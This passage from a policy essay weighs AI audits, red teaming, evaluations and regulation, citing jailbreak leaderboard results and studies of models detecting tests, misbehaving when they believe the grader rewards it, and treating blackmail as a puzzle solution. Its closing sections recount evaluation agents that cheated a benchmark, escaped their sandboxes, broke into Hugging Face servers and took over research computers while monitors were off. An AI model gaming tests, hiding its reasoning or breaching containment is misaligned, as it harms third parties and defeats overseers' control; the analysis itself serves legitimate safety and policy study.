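Financial auditing shows that outsiders can examine sensitive records without ruining the companies involved. A system card resembles a financial statement, because the company writes it and an auditor could check it against internal evidence. Safeguards resemble the internal controls that prevent errors and theft. But financial auditors have detailed accounting rules and can measure most of what they check in money. AI auditors have no common unit for risk, and the system they examine may change within days.

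Finance also shows how audits fail. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking work it had helped to design, for a client whose fees it depended on. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar dependence on large clients in their account of Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 after its auditors had approved accounts that included money the company didn't have.

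The Transparency Coalition draws a more hopeful lesson from Enron, which is that auditors now know one fraud can destroy them, because Andersen collapsed too. But Andersen already had that reason to be careful and still approved Enron's accounts. After Enron, Congress restricted consulting by auditors and created a public board to inspect their work. Its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors following procedures so mechanically that they could miss larger problems. Many people also believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise only "reasonable assurance" and have a poor record of detecting deliberate deception. An AI company could benefit from the same misunderstanding if the public took an AAL-1 audit as proof that its model was safe.

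The main warning from aviation is about companies that certify themselves. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated so much of its work that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of those employees reported undue pressure from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Congress limited self-certification in 2020.

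The Boeing case is good evidence against letting AI developers assess their own work, but it doesn't show that private auditors would do better. Boeing already had an outside regulator, which delegated much of its work to the company. An auditor that lacked the expertise to question a developer's engineers might rely on them in the same way. Aviation regulators can also ground an aircraft, whereas the auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose could only report what they found. Commercial aviation's excellent safety record can't be credited to outside inspection alone, because airlines and manufacturers also face design approval, mandatory accident reports and sometimes criminal charges.

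### Auditing without a settled standard

Critics can fairly ask what criteria an AI auditor would apply, and Brundage and colleagues agree that no accepted and sufficiently detailed ones exist. An accountant can say that a company has broken an accounting rule, but no comparable rules set how much risk a frontier model may pose or how much testing is enough. If auditors choose their own criteria, two of them could reach different conclusions about the same company, and the company could hire the more lenient one. Lawmakers could write the criteria instead, but if they write detailed ones too early, auditors may spend their time checking requirements that no longer fit the technology.

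Supporters reply that auditors can begin with specific claims. If a company says that its filters run on all traffic, an auditor can look for unfiltered traffic. If it says that it tested a model before staff used it, an auditor can compare the dates. Auditors can answer such questions without deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the answers would have been useful in several of the recent incidents. Auditors would also learn which claims they can check and which are too vague, which could help others write better standards.

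The reply works for claims that are precise and important. But a company may claim only that it "thought about safety" before a release, and an auditor who confirms this tells the public almost nothing. Audits may even encourage vague claims, because a company can't fail an audit over a commitment it never made. SaferAI's comparison showed that many safety frameworks are already this vague.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge companies against the law and good industry practice as well as their own promises, and they support disclosure rules that would force companies to make meaningful claims. The FRONTIER Act includes both ideas. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so that a company couldn't pass its compliance audit by promising nothing.

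The bill sets a more ambitious standard for the verifiers, who would have to judge whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. The bill doesn't say how to measure the risk or the benefits, and an expert on bioweapons has no special ability to estimate a model's benefits to medicine or the economy. A model with very large expected benefits could also pass despite a risk many people would consider unacceptable. A verifier can establish whether the filters were on, but weighing a small chance of mass death against economic growth is a political judgement, and the bill would leave much of it to a company that the developer hires.

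## The case against relying on any of these measures

Some people doubt that testing, red teaming, disclosure or audits will make AI much safer, but their reasons lead to very different policies. One group thinks checks achieve little until someone has the power to stop a company, so it wants stronger laws. Another thinks a weak check can be worse than none because people trust the result too much. A third opposes forcing companies to run checks that nobody has shown to work.

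### Checks without the power to stop a company

An evaluator that finds a dangerous ability can tell the developer and, if its contract allows, the public, but it can't keep the model off the market. Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, conclude that evaluations are worth little until a law requires someone to act on them. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, assumed that regulations would require outside audits and action after a worrying result when it explained how evaluations would reduce risk. The campaigners argue that evaluators have drawn money and attention away from the effort to pass such laws.

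The campaigners also object that, under evaluations, a company can keep building until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. They think that when experts can't agree whether a technology might kill everyone, its builders should have to prove that it won't. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that a new drug is both safe and effective before they sell it.

The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, as they often are. The UK AI Security Institute says it doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe", so the best result a model can get is that the testers found nothing alarming. Today a company can release a model after such a result, but it couldn't if it had to prove the model was safe.

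Part of this criticism is out of date, because Illinois now requires annual audits and the EU's code of practice provides for outside evaluation. But an audit requirement doesn't oblige a company to stop selling a model. Under California's law, a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety framework can be fined up to $1 million and can still keep the model on sale.

Defenders of evaluators reply that legislators can't require a test nobody has invented, and that once working methods exist, a law only has to make them compulsory. The American freeze on Anthropic's models in June 2026 supports this reply, because the government had the power to stop a release but no agreed test for when to lift the order. The complaint about money and attention remains, but it is hard to assess because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved by lobbying.

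### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wants government power behind the checks, but he opposes a ban. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He proposes five elements for a law, as described by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

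- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using a new one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
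- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly an employee's access.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself without human involvement. For example, a company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

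*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports a suggested wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has set itself a wait of 14 days. It also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment.

The proposal covers training and internal use, which makes it much stronger than a power over releases alone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI, so a ban on releasing their model would not have stopped them. Amodei argues for compulsion because, even if most companies behave well, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

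The proposal doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. But if the government has to show that a risk is unacceptable, a model with inconclusive results still goes ahead, which is what the campaigners object to. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman came closer to the campaigners' position on this point in a memo published the same day. They argued, according to VandeHei and Allen, for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with labs proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

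Neither idea is close to becoming law. On September 29 the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.

### When passing a check misleads people

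Feffer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that treating red teaming as a cure for every AI risk verges on "security theater", a display that makes people feel safer without protecting them. They compared industry exercises and research papers and found that red teams differed in their purpose, the system they attacked, their resources, and what anyone did with the results. They accepted that companies might use red teaming effectively in private, but objected to the public use of a vague term as a guarantee.

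A clean red-teaming result can mislead customers who don't know how thorough the testing was. Suppose that 30% of new models have a serious flaw. A thorough red team finds the flaw 90% of the time, a hurried one finds it 20% of the time, and neither ever reports a flaw that isn't there. After a clean result from the thorough team, the chance that the model is flawed falls to about 4% (0.03 ÷ 0.73). After a clean result from the hurried team, it is still about 26% (0.24 ÷ 0.94). If a company says only that its model "passed red teaming", a customer may assume the chance is 4% when it is 26%. The weak check could then increase the danger, because a hospital that would otherwise have limited what the model could do might give it access to patient records.

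Critics of "audit-washing" make the same argument about audits. A company can choose a narrow scope, pass, and advertise the result as if it covered the whole business, even if the auditor made no mistakes. Voluntary disclosure carries a similar risk. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a company can publish the results that flatter it.

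Test scores can also mislead when the test measures the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found many benchmarks meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless mostly tracked a model's general ability. A developer could improve its safety score on such a test by training a more capable model, which might well be more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

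Some of the criticism from 2024 is now less fair. The best evaluators now report which safeguards were on, how long they had to test and what the developer changed afterwards, as SecureBio did for GPT-6.2. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to state the attacker's budget. Brundage and colleagues have proposed assurance levels that would show readers how much an auditor had taken on trust. California now penalises some misleading statements about compliance with a safety framework.

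A company can call a much weaker exercise "red teaming", and the Singapore Consensus still called AI auditing immature in July 2026. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients, as saying that many commercial evaluations don't measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Tests that find no problems have also become harder to interpret, because models now more often detect that they are being tested.

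The critics have shown that many checks are weak and that companies publicise them. They have less evidence that customers or regulators took greater risks as a result. The closest parallel is the public's overconfidence in clean financial audits. If the critics are right, giving a government the power to block releases wouldn't solve the problem, because officials could trust a weak test as easily as customers do. It would be more useful to require every report to state what the check could have missed, and to stop counting a minimal check as evidence of safety.

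### The case against mandates

Opponents of mandates can accept that companies should test their models, but they object to laws that force every developer to pay for measures with unproven benefits. David Sacks, the most prominent opponent, was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology. In a September interview with CBS News, he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

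Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. He argued that testing, audits and embedded evaluators are largely fixed costs, which a big lab with a single family of models can absorb but a company that makes many small, specialised models can't. If he is right, the rules would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competitors whether or not they made anyone safer.

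The argument that audits cost too much is stronger for startups than for large developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At $600,000, it would take up 12% of a startup's $5 million annual budget. But the compliance audits in the FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Three annual audits at $600,000 would cost such a company $1.8 million, or less than 0.2% of that spending. Staff time would add to the cost, and deeper audits would cost several times more, but a company of that size could afford them.

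The objection is stronger against laws that define the frontier by computing power. In October Sacks criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. He warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, but he also said that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). A fixed threshold does tend to cover more companies over time. The cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Bengio and colleagues. At that rate, the leading models two years after a law passed would cost about twelve times as much to train as those at the frontier when it passed (3.5²). Legislators could address this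 by raising the threshold regularly.

VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their protections. Exempting startups from a law may leave some of these models unchecked, but covering startups would impose the burden Sacks describes.

A company's support for regulation doesn't show whether its motive is safety or advantage, since either would lead it to ask for rules. The content of those rules is better evidence. Amodei's proposal would let the government stop Anthropic from training or releasing its own models, which is a risky request if the only aim is to hold back competitors, though it could still hurt smaller rivals more than Anthropic. A person can also fear regulatory capture and still want regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool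 for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Liability instead of approval

Sacks would rather rely on market pressure and product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks rejected any approval process that would replace liability. Sacks also wrote that companies could agree not to build superintelligence if they didn't want it, and told those that wanted to slow down to do so without asking for an exemption from antitrust law.

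The advantages of liability are that nobody has to decide in advance which test matters, and a company whose products do no harm pays nothing. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column written almost entirely by Anthropic's Claude, according to its author, argues that large companies can easily absorb audits, whereas liability grows with what a product does.

Liability works less well for the harms that worry the people calling for a ban. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and victims may be unable to trace an attack to a particular model. Bengio and colleagues add that many AI harms fall on third parties and that legal responsibility remains unclear. Liability may also discourage companies from recording dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible defect could later help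 an opponent in court.

Governments can also combine liability with regulation. From December 9, 2026, the EU will apply strict liability to standalone software, so victims won't have to prove negligence. Its AI Act applies alongside these liability rules.

### The politics of evaluators

A law that required outside evaluation would give power to whoever did the evaluating. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that senior figures in the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism in September 2026. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its supporters give priority to catastrophic risks from AI. Critics also targeted evaluators with ties to the movement, above all METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

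Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes AI safety evaluators as a partisan class presenting itself as neutral, and likens them to the disinformation specialists whom the group accuses of building a "censorship industry". Its evidence includes the claim that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, which is irrelevant to whether METR measures AI systems correctly.

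The personal ties that Curi describes are more relevant. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. METR said that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the labs are well suited to evaluating models.

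These ties are a good reason to require disclosure of interests and to rotate evaluators, but they don't show that METR's findings were wrong. The complaint also comes from opposing sides. Sacks's allies fear that evaluators will help the big labs restrict their competitors, while campaigners for a ban think evaluators are too dependent on the labs to restrict them.

The people attacking evaluators have interests too. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have amplified the campaign to keep AI unregulated. He accepts that well-funded groups are also promoting warnings about AI and deserve scepticism. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics call the administration's attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

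### The evidence dilemma

The argument over mandates stems from the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting before there is good evidence and waiting while people may be exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that early measures may fail or cause harm, but their report makes no policy recommendations, so they don't say which mistake would be worse.

Supporters of "evidence-based AI policy" worry more about acting too early. In 2024, 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued that policies involving a large commitment should rest on a high standard of evidence. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted governments to keep to existing rules until researchers understood AI's "marginal" risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Asking about marginal risk is sensible, because restricting a chatbot achieves little if it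 tells a would-be attacker only what a search engine would.

Casper and colleagues reply that a demand for evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies control much of what researchers would need to see, and they pay for or carry out much of the research. Tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used calls for more proof to delay regulation for years. Five of the 17 researchers in Bommasani's group, including a vice president at Meta, had business ties that the article didn't list. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but neither they nor the history of tobacco refutes its argument, because a company can demand more evidence in bad faith when the evidence really is thin.

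The critics' better argument is that a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. If each launch had carried a 10% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still have happened about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). A few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence that one is unlikely, especially while the technology keeps changing.

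### What the missing evidence justifies

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which covers what developers may do (such as a ban on releasing a certain model), from process regulation, which covers how they work (such as a duty to register a model or report an accident). They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they see it as a reason not to postpone process regulation, which would help to supply the missing understanding.

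They propose 15 such measures, including incident reports, whistleblower protection, written risk assessments and compulsory third-party assessments. In February 2025, they compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US and found that none fully required third-party assessments.

Whether missing evidence justifies requiring more than disclosure depends on why it is missing. Sometimes a company has the evidence and keeps it private. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat occasionally threatened users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A duty to disclose serious incidents would be enough in a case like this, if the company complied honestly.

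Disclosure can't reveal the result of a test that nobody ran. Requiring it may even discourage testing, because a company that doesn't look for a danger has nothing to report. This is a reason to require companies to test for specified dangers and keep records. It is also a reason for some outside verification, since a company may leave things out. California's allegation that OpenAI didn't disclose most of its loss-of-control incidents shows why a regulator might want someone to inspect the records.

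Opponents of mandates, however, ask whether checks reduce harm. Nobody knows, including the companies, because researchers would have to compare developers that undergo a check with similar ones that don't. A mandate could help answer this if regulators phased it in and measured the results, but a law that applied to every developer on the same day would leave no comparison group.

Casper and colleagues may also understate the cost. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is convincing for registering a model but less convincing for an audit that costs $1 million or more. They respond to the objection that all 15 measures would be too burdensome by saying that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. That response applies only to leading developers, so it supports a mandate limited to the largest companies better than one that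 covers everybody.

The reply therefore justifies going beyond disclosure and requiring the largest developers to test, keep records, report incidents and let someone verify what they report, with a date for reviewing whether these requirements helped. It doesn't justify a power to forbid releases, which Casper and colleagues would count as substantive regulation. People who want that power need a different argument, based on how severe and irreversible the harm could be.

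## Can tests show that a system is safe?

The case for a law that requires tests, or lets officials block a release because of a test result, depends partly on how much a result can prove. Suppose evaluators send an AI system 3,000 harmful requests and it refuses every one. Its true failure rate may be zero, or just low enough that 3,000 requests didn't produce a failure.

### What a clean result rules out

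If a system fails on a share p of requests and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would make this result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% (3 ÷ 3,000).

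At that rate, a chatbot that received 10 million similar requests would fail 10,000 times. This is the worst case consistent with the test results, and the real number could be far lower. To reduce the worst case to ten failures, evaluators would need 3 million trials without a failure.

Even if each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To show that the attacker's overall chance was below 5%, evaluators would need about 58,000 trials with no successful attack.

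Real trials are rarely independent. If the 3,000 test requests are rewordings of 30 basic ideas, and a system that refuses one wording nearly always refuses the others, the evaluators have in effect run 30 trials. The limit then rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

Attackers' attempts aren't independent either, which can help or hurt them. If one wording in 1,000 always works and the rest never do, repeating a failed request never works, but anyone who finds a wording that works can use it every time and share it with others.

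The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a fair sample of the ones the system will receive. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. It should do about as well on more questions of the same kind, but real tasks don't come from a standard set. Attackers also deliberately look for whatever the testers missed.

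### FAR.AI's leaderboard and minimal standard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 29, 2026), a comparison published by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, shows how much the choice of sample can matter. The researchers tested the flagship models of four companies with 1,500 combinations of widely available techniques for getting past safeguards. They generated 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

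The researchers had 360 harmful requests covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They first tried each combination on a few requests and continued only with the combinations that worked. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of the five areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
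|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

Against the same Gemini safeguards, 1.8% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert's. A developer that tested only random combinations would have underestimated a skilled attacker's success rate by a factor of about 26.

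The zeros for Claude and GPT are encouraging, but a success rate of 0.3% could still produce no successes in 1,000 random trials. With more than 100 million possible combinations, roughly 300,000 could work without any appearing in the sample. In a sample of 600 responses that people checked by hand, the automated scoring missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful ones, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows. The study also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which take more resources but can be more effective against strong safeguards.

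FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks when it tested GPT-5.5, an earlier model. But experts at the UK AI Security Institute had already found one that worked on the cyber requests OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness before FAR.AI ran its test. If it hadn't, the test missed that jailbreak.

With the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimal standard that requires a model to withstand known or easily discovered attacks of these kinds, using defences that other developers already use. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly fell short, so at most two of the four flagship models met it. The standard is deliberately low, and FAR.AI says that meeting it doesn't certify a model as secure.

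The results raise doubts about how some developers test their own models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes that labs have usually described their safeguards in their own terms, by comparing a model with its predecessor. Such a comparison can be accurate but misleading. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas. A developer who reported only the biology results could truthfully have claimed a large improvement.

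The leaderboard can't show whether Grok's developer missed weaknesses that an outsider could find for $58, or knew about them and released the model anyway. Better testing would solve the first problem, but solving the second would require someone to act on the results. Developers also have no common measure to report against. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or to compare them across models.

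### Why a capability score is a lower bound

A capability score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, and the model's actual ability can be much higher. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Newer models show the same effect. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark with the benchmark developer's software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. A score is a valid lower bound only if the model completed the tasks as intended, which is why METR left reward hacking out of its estimate for GPT-5.4.

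If a test doesn't elicit a dangerous ability, the developer can't conclude that its model lacks that ability. It can conclude only that evaluators with certain tools, time and access couldn't elicit it. This is useful to know if the evaluators did at least as well as any likely attacker would. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, partly because evaluators can work with versions of the model that have no safety training. They are less sure that evaluators can outperform states, which have far more resources and might steal the model.

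The argument works less well for harm that an AI system might cause on its own. A human attacker has to find a way to draw out an ability, just as an evaluator does, but a misaligned system might use abilities that no evaluator discovered. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that tests of today's model can show that the next one will be safe. Developers hope that weaker versions of a dangerous ability will appear first, as a warning, but the full ability could appear at the same time.

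Failing a test is still decent evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability if the model falls far short and the evaluators tried hard to elicit it. No test has strictly proved that GPT-2, a 2019 model that often wrote incoherent text, couldn't plan a sophisticated cyberattack, but such proof is unnecessary. Failure is weaker evidence for frontier models, because some have already crossed their developers' own danger thresholds and others may be close.

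### A laboratory trial compared with written tests

A high score can also exaggerate the danger, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Gemini's wins over human experts in the comparison by Reed and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could advise a novice very well, but they don't show that the novice would succeed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for help with tasks in a real laboratory that resembled steps in producing a virus. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

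This doesn't show that AI made no difference, because only about nine people completed the core tasks and the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

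The trial is still better evidence about novices than any written test, because it measured what people did. It suggests that in mid-2025 the main obstacle for a novice was practical skill, which good written answers don't easily replace. It is weaker evidence about trained scientists, or about the much stronger models of late 2026. A laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse, so its results will usually be about models that companies have already replaced.

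### Models that recognise a test

Test results can be misleading if an AI model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently because of it. Similarly, many drivers are more careful during a driving test than they are a year later.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about where the conversations had come from. They then calculated how often the model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 50%, and the models ranged from 76% to 89%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. In a 2025 study of nine models by Needham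 and colleagues, the best had reached 83%, although the two studies used different transcripts.

Some of this apparent skill at recognising tests reflects who wrote the transcripts. Every model that judged them rated those written by Claude models as more like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues adjusted their scores to reduce this effect. Because they asked the models directly, the results show that a model can recognise a test, but not how often it considers the possibility without being asked.

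Researchers also check whether a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test when nobody has asked, which is less common than saying so when asked. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 did this in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). This figure probably understates how often the model recognises a test, because it can do so without writing it down.

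Schoen and Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI in March 2026, traced how this kind of reasoning developed in the company's o3 model during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful work. The share of alignment-test samples in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training included no alignment tests, so the model hadn't learned to recognise them from practice. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

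Reasoning about hidden graders and oversight seems to be much rarer in ordinary use than in tests. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses it sampled, though these came from different models than those tested. So evaluators may be studying behaviour that their tests provoke.

Safety training can also make test results harder to interpret. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, the model misbehaved in 95.2% of samples late in its capability training and in 0.7% at release. The share of samples in which it reasoned about oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had learned not to write down what it was thinking.

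### When beliefs about the grader change the score

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research shows how much a model's understanding of a test can affect its behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took a version of o3 from late in its capability training, before any safety training, and trained two copies of it on invented documents. The first copy's documents implied that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second copy's documents implied the reverse.

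Both copies then took the same test. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the task without the tool. The copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so beliefs about the grader affected the model's behavior much more later in training.

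An evaluator who saw only the second copy would have recorded a 9% rate of broken promises and might have considered the model fairly honest. That score was accurate for the model under that copy's belief, but it would have poorly predicted the model's behavior when it thought dishonesty would be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, warns that such a model may score highly on alignment tests. In that case, a good score can't distinguish it from a model that is honest for its own reasons.

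The experiment didn't test the version of o3 that the public used, which had gone through safety training. The researchers also instilled the beliefs artificially, but they had a good reason. When their instructions include a statement about the grader, models often treat it as a trick and may then behave as the tester seems to want.

A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini acted less ethically than usual when it took a scenario for a puzzle or a piece of fiction, and more ethically when it took it for a trap or a safety test. In some cases it treated blackmail as the solution to a puzzle. The researchers compared the model's stated reasoning with its actions, so they can't be sure that the reasoning caused the actions. If it did, an alignment test could overestimate how often the model misbehaves in real use as well as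 underestimate it, although people often assume that only underestimates are possible.

More realistic tests would help, but the same researchers say it is very hard to get a model to do something alarming without adding drama that makes the scenario look artificial. *The Evaluation Differential* instead recommends that if evidence shows a model behaves differently in tests, its developer should claim only that it behaved well under conditions like those of the test.

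### How a test harmed another company

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains why the setup was risky. To find out what its models could do, the company ran them without many of the protections that customers' versions have. Most of the activity came from a powerful research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The tasks were also very hard. They included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution, but the agents rarely gave up.

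The agents set up a message board to share what they learned. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). During the attack, 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and July 13. Within four hours they had worked out how to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat.

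The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, then took full control of a group of research computers at OpenAI. None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had the answers but wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found them. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, but others continued.

OpenAI had some warning. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July didn't know how serious that activity was. They had the affected service rebuilt and restarted the tests. OpenAI's security systems raised the alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

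OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it hadn't turned them on for these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, but evaluators can't always use those protections in a capability test.

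### What a safer test environment needs

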